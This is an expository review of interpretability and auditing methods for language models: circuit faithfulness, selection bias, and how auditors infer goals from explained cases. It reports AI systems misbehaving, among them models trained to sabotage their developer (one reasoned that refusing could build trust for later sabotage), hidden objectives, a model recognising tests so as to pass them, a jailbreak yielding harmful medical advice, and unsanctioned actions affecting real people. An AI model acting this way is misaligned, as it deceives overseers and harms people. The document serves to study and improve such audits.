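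Two neurons count as similar on a prompt if they respond to similar things (similarity $r$) and have similar effects on the output (similarity $o$). Their combined similarity is the harmonic mean $2ro/(r+o)$, with negative values of $r$ and $o$ set to zero. Neurons with $r=0.9$ and $o=0.1$ get only 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.5. This keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but push towards different answers. In tests on questions about state capitals, at most 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on every likely next word, compared with 10–23% for standard clustering methods.

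The method then averages each pair's similarity over the prompts whose graphs contain both neurons. Two neurons that appear together on only one prompt out of 100 and agree there therefore get the same score as two that agree on all 100. If one neuron is missing from a graph, ADAG treats the comparison as unobserved, even though the neuron may be missing because the model worked differently on that prompt. And if two neurons have a similarity of 0.8 on one prompt and opposite effects on another, the second prompt counts as 0, so their average is 0.4, the same as for two neurons with a similarity of 0.4 on both.

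Neurons that never appear together get a similarity of zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts. This is a problem for explanations that keep only one of several interchangeable parts, like the short lists for the princess and the prince. ADAG would tend to put such parts in different groups, unless other neurons similar to both linked them.

After forming the groups, Arora and colleagues have one language model describe each group and another predict the group's profile from the description. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles. For the capitals questions, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 on what the groups respond to and 0.81 on what they do to the output, while human descriptions averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The automatic method had an advantage because it kept the best-scoring of several attempts. It also calculates each correlation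 over all prompts, so a description can score well and still be wrong about a few of them.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* instead groups features by how they respond to a set of specially written prompts. Tests that swapped one entity for another suggested that features in early and late layers differ in how well they generalise, so a group found on a few prompts may not behave the same way on others.

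### What an average can hide

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) that a circuit with a good average score can still fail on ordinary prompts. They tested published circuits for three tasks: IOI, the docstring task (completing the descriptions of parameters in Python functions), and the greater-than task (completing a range of years with a later year). For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for all million pairs.

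| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst IOI cases involved a romantic gift, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that some parts of the model outside the circuit are active on these prompts but not on most other IOI prompts. The greater-than circuit performed much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. The IOI mean is also high, perhaps partly because the corrupted prompts could differ from the clean ones in places and objects as well as names.

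An average also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. For example, Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by removing whole heads. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, so scores from different studies can't simply be pooled.

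An average can also hide the weakness Zhang found in IOI circuits, which matched the model's correct answers far more often than its mistakes. If a model answers 99% of prompts correctly, and a circuit matches 98% of its correct answers but only 25% of its mistakes, the circuit still agrees with the model on 97.3% of all prompts.

Testing an explanation only on its own prompt has the opposite weakness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a small circuit can match the model on one input but be far off on all others, while a larger circuit can be less accurate on that input but closer to the model overall. Suppose a model outputs $x$ for every input $x$, and a researcher wants to explain its output for $x=1$. A circuit that always outputs 1 is exactly right on this input and wrong on all others, while a circuit that outputs $x+0.1$ is off by only 0.1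 on every input.

It therefore helps to look at the whole range of errors across prompts, which doesn't require a huge sample. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many random prompts are needed to put an upper limit on the errors of most prompts. If 95% of all prompts have errors below some value, the probability that 59 random prompts all do is $0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$, so there is about a 95% chance that the worst error among the 59 is at least that value. For the value that 99% of prompts stay below, the same calculation gives 299 prompts. The limit doesn't apply to the rarest failures, or to kinds of prompts that were not in the sample. The IOI prompts included only eight different objects, and the researchers think the circuit could do very badly on others.

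## What an auditor can infer about a model's goals from explained cases

Most of the experiments so far involved narrow tasks, such as predicting a name. An auditor of a language model usually has a broader question, such as whether a chatbot flatters people because it aims to win their approval. A *goal* here is an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about, even when doing so requires different means.

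Suppose the chatbot praises a weak business plan, and the explanation of this reply includes a feature that researchers have labelled "approval". To get from this explanation to a goal, the auditor has to establish four claims:

1. The approval feature caused this reply.
2. The same mechanism produces the model's other flattering replies.
3. The mechanism serves a goal, which is to win users' approval.
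4. The goal will govern what the model does in new situations.

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence. An auditor who is 90% sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only $0.9^4\approx 66\%$ sure that all four are true.

### Causes and labels

The auditor has to intervene on the approval feature to show that it caused the reply. Weakening the feature should remove the praise, and weakening other features of similar strength should not. If another method explains the same reply without the approval feature, the two explanations conflict. Both may be sufficient, since more than one circuit can be sufficient, but then the reply may not depend on the feature at all. Very short explanations may also fail once other parts of the model are restored, as the six-part explanation of the princess prompt did.

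*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes a convincing explanation that failed such a test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for features that distinguish the IOI prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong from those it gets right, using 300 prompts and the 24,576 features of one sparse autoencoder. The feature most strongly associated with failure had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys. It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. In 45 of the prompts, one person gives the other "the keys", so perhaps the model confused house keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

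But removing the feature from these 45 prompts did not improve accuracy, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers generated prompts with five random seeds, the model failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys every time, but this feature ranked first in only one run. These checks supported the finding about behaviour but not the internal explanation. Nine other features were almost as strongly associated with failure, so they may have carried the same information after this one was removed. The removal test therefore rules out the feature as the only cause, but not the broader idea that the second meaning of "keys" confuses the model.

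The auditor also relies on the label "approval" being right. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head that earlier work had described as attending to the previous token. On 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A label may fit the cases used to choose it but not the next one, so two explanations that both include "approval" can describe different things.

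Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. A simple control is to run the same method on a random network. If an "approval" feature turns up there too, the auditor should attribute it to the method rather than the model.

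### An invented example with 60 replies

Suppose an auditor explains 30 flattering replies and finds the approval feature in 24 of them. This sounds like a recurring cause. But the feature also appears in 21 of 30 explained replies that contain no flattery. The *likelihood ratio* compares the two rates:

$$\frac{24/30}{21/30}=\frac{0.80}{0.70}\approx 1.14.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the feature is equally common in both kinds of reply. If the auditor initially gave a reply a 50% chance of being flattering, finding the feature in its explanation would raise that chance to only 53%. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.85 to 1.5, so the feature may be no more common in flattering replies than in others. It may simply be useful for addressing a user, as some attention heads and MLP blocks are used in every task.

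The auditor's choice of cases can make even this weak figure misleading. Suppose the auditor started with 50 replies of each kind and kept only those with readable explanations. An explanation of flattery is easy to read if it includes "approval" and hard to follow if it doesn't, so the auditor would mostly keep the flattering replies whose explanations include it.

| Explanation | Flattering replies | Ordinary replies |
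|---|---|---|
| Readable, with the feature | 24 | 21 |
| Readable, without the feature | 6 | 9 |
| Unreadable, with the feature | 1 | 14 |
| Unreadable, without the feature | 19 | 6 |

Before the selection, the feature appeared in 25 of the 50 explanations of flattering replies and 35 of the 50 explanations of ordinary ones, a ratio of 0.71, so it was a sign that a reply was not flattering. The selection reversed this because it discarded 19 flattering replies without the feature and only one with it.

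A high ratio would not be enough evidence either. The ratio for the feature about cryptographic keys was $(42/61)/(3/239)\approx 55$, and removing the feature still did not help. To show that a mechanism recurs, the auditor has to intervene on flattering replies that were not used to find it. If the explanations of these replies involve other parts of the model, a transfer test can help show whether the parts are interchangeable or the model flatters people for several reasons.

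### Two goals that fit the same cases

A mechanism that recurs in every flattering reply may still serve a different goal from the one the auditor has in mind. One model might praise people to win their approval, and another to get a high score from whoever grades its replies. If the user grades every reply in the audit, both goals predict the same behaviour. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two goals and $D$ the audited cases. By Bayes' rule,

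$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If the cases $D$ are equally likely under goals $A$ and $B$, then $P(D\mid A)/P(D\mid B)=1$, and the auditor's opinion about which goal the model has should not change, whether there are 60 cases or 6,000.

To tell the goals apart, the auditor needs a case where they would lead to different behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model knows that a fact-checker will grade the reply. The model may also have neither goal and praise people out of habit, because training rewarded praise. If a user marks down every compliment, a model that seeks approval should stop complimenting them, while one that praises out of habit should continue.

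The same action can fit two different goals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company. In one test, a supposed employee pressed such a model to release another AI system without authorisation. It refused, as a well-behaved model would, so nobody could have inferred from the refusal alone that it was thinking about sabotage. But in its written reasoning, it had considered that if this was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more autonomy for sabotage later.

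Conflicting explanations are especially informative about a model's goals. Suppose some explanations of flattering replies include a feature for the user's feelings, and others include a feature for being graded. This difference may be the best available evidence about which goal the model has, or whether it has both. An auditor who averages the explanations, or keeps only the features they share, loses that evidence.

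### What 60 sampled cases can rule out

In a second invented example, the auditor draws 60 cases at random and finds none that contradicts the supposed goal. The calculation that limits a circuit's errors on random prompts also gives a 95% upper bound on the share $p$ of all cases that contradict the goal. The bound is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^{60}=0.05$:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%.$$

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one case in 20 contradicts the goal. For a model that gives millions of replies, there could still be many exceptions, and lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases. The auditor must also decide beforehand what would count as a contradiction, because a vague enough goal fits every case.

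The calculation assumes the auditor could judge every case in the sample. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts. At that rate, an auditor would need about 240 prompts to collect 60 readable explanations. If all 60 fit the goal, the 4.9% bound applies only to prompts with readable explanations. The other 180 prompts could all contradict the goal, which would make the share of contrary cases 75%.

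The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the 60. A bound from a random sample of ordinary conversations doesn't apply when the model controls a company's servers, or when its input suggests that nobody is watching. Conflicts between explanations can give some warning that a bound won't carry over to other inputs. If the model flatters people through one mechanism in business advice and another in medical advice, the auditor has little reason to extend a bound from business to medicine.

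### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a hidden goal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

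*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an experiment in which teams audited a model with a concealed goal, using techniques that included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several teams identified both the objective and the specific biases, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to these failed. The experiment shows that auditors can uncover a concealed goal, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so from internal explanations alone. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a copy of the model on which others can test their methods, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

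A newer method depends less on the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They gave these descriptions to AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the training data.

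#### A benchmark with 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and every set included ordinary chat.

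| Tools | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion from varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message from varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose opening the investigator supplies, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools examined only what the model wrote. Tools that used the model's internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

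Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could uncover relevant information without improving the investigation, because the agent used the tool too little, could not distinguish the relevant evidence from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might make better use of the same tools.

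The sparse autoencoder tool also selected for readability. It showed the agent only the positions in a text where the active features shared a theme, because the researchers thought the others were probably noise. This is a sensible way to shorten a long list, but if the dictionary has no good features for a hidden behaviour, the filter may discard the positions where that behaviour is visible, just as the auditor in the first example discarded explanations without "approval".

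The choice of cases also mattered for behavioural evidence. In another condition, the agent could read transcripts from an automated auditor called Petri, whose standard scenarios mostly offered a chance to commit serious sabotage. With these transcripts, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it had only chat. But it identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60.

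The agent could make ten guesses in each run, and the run succeeded if at least one was correct. The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool suggests hypotheses, but not whether an auditor can tell the right hypothesis from nine wrong ones. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to make that distinction.

#### Finding three saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues tested the procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of five models, three trained saboteurs and two benign. A human researcher who did not know which was which had two hours to classify the models and got all five right. The researcher relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, not on explanations from inside the network. The saboteurs were also relatively easy to catch because they had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

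The automated auditor's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but these did not stand out in summaries of thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other, milder problems. The human found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An average over explanations could similarly hide a dangerous goal that affects only a few replies.

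A few clear transcripts can show that a model sometimes tries to sabotage its developer, but no number of harmless transcripts can show that it never would. The researcher put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur, but could say only that it was below 50% for the benign models, which also had some suspicious transcripts.

### Audits of models in use

Developers audit a model before release and publish the results in a system card, and some of these audits now use internal evidence to interpret what the model does in a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to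 pass them. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

If a model misbehaves in 8% of cases, a random sample of 60 has only a $0.92^{60}\approx 0.7\%$ chance of containing no misbehaviour, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the 0%. The tests drew on situations that the model treated differently from real use, so no number of them would have given a valid bound. An internal explanation revealed the problem, but the 8% figure comes from behaviour after the intervention. Any disturbance of a model's activations can change what it does, so such a result needs a control in which researchers subtract an unrelated vector of the same size.

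In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions of activations to find transcripts in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The evidence for this belief was internal, and the researchers checked their conclusion with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and variations of the prompt. Such checks matter because the training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct an activation but does not explicitly reward faithful ones. A description of an activation also doesn't identify which parts of the model produced an output. It may show that the model had registered a test, but researchers need an intervention to show that this changed its behaviour.

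Case selection is also a problem when auditors investigate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns 43 runs in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while connected to the internet. In nine of them, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic examined one of the nine transcripts in depth and also looked at the other eight. Starting with the runs that went wrong is sensible, but if an auditor finds a feature for, say, recklessness in all nine, its significance depends on how often it was active in the other 34.

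#### From single audits to a claim about risk

Developers also use audits to support much broader claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of the processes that produced the current models, and an alignment assessment of those models. The report makes a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It lists as limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects. Both would undermine the inference from audited cases to new situations.

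METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their agreement therefore rests on the models' capabilities and hardly at all on internal or behavioural evidence about the models' goals.

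The review was brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So published examples can give a more favourable picture than the full set. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

### Explanations as hypotheses

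Explanations of single cases are still useful, because an auditor can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test its predictions on new cases. This doesn't require a complete account of the model. To test whether the approval feature drives flattery, for example, the auditor might predict that weakening the feature will remove the praise from most of 40 new flattering replies and leave their factual content unchanged. If the prediction succeeds and weakening a control feature has no such effect, the auditor has good evidence for the first two claims in the chain, even if other explanations of the same replies exist.

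Arora and colleagues applied their automatic grouping of neurons to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) that had led an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give harmful medical advice. Among the neurons responsible, the method found groups that the researchers could use to steer the model's output. This result is more useful than a readable description alone because someone can check it by changing the activations and reading the new advice.

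Two of the largest interpretability teams now take this approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving particular problems and measuring progress by empirical feedback. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

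Lindsey also gives a reason not to rely on behaviour alone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Future models might therefore not write out the kind of reasoning that exposed the saboteur's motive for refusing, and auditors would have to look for such a motive in the activations.

The defence works better for claims that a model does a particular thing for a particular reason than for the claim that it has no dangerous goal. An auditor can test every hypothesis that the explanations suggest and still miss a goal that none of them suggests. To rule such goals out, the auditor would need to know how much of the model's behaviour the explanations fail to cover, so the failed explanations matter as much as the successful ones.

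### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can judge the step from explained cases to a goal only if the auditor also reports what surrounded the successful explanations:

- How the auditor chose the cases, whether at random, by a score, after an incident or because the explanations were readable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a good model for this. It describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that missed some of the relevant ones, and a later scan of about 481 million. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of these to Claude for review, and the scan found four incidents in all.
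- How many explanations the auditor attempted, and how many were unreadable or failed to reproduce the model's output.
- Which controls the auditor used and what they showed. The most useful are ordinary cases without the suspicious behaviour, interventions on unrelated features of similar strength, and the same method applied to a network with random weights.
- How often the important parts came back in repeated extractions, with new prompts, different random seeds and at least one other method.
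- Whether each explanation transferred to cases that played no part in finding it. The auditor should give the results in both directions and for each kind of situation.
- Which conflicts remain unresolved. These include explanations that cannot both be true of the model and rival goals that fit every audited case. For each, the auditor should name the experiment that would decide between them, even if nobody has run it yet.
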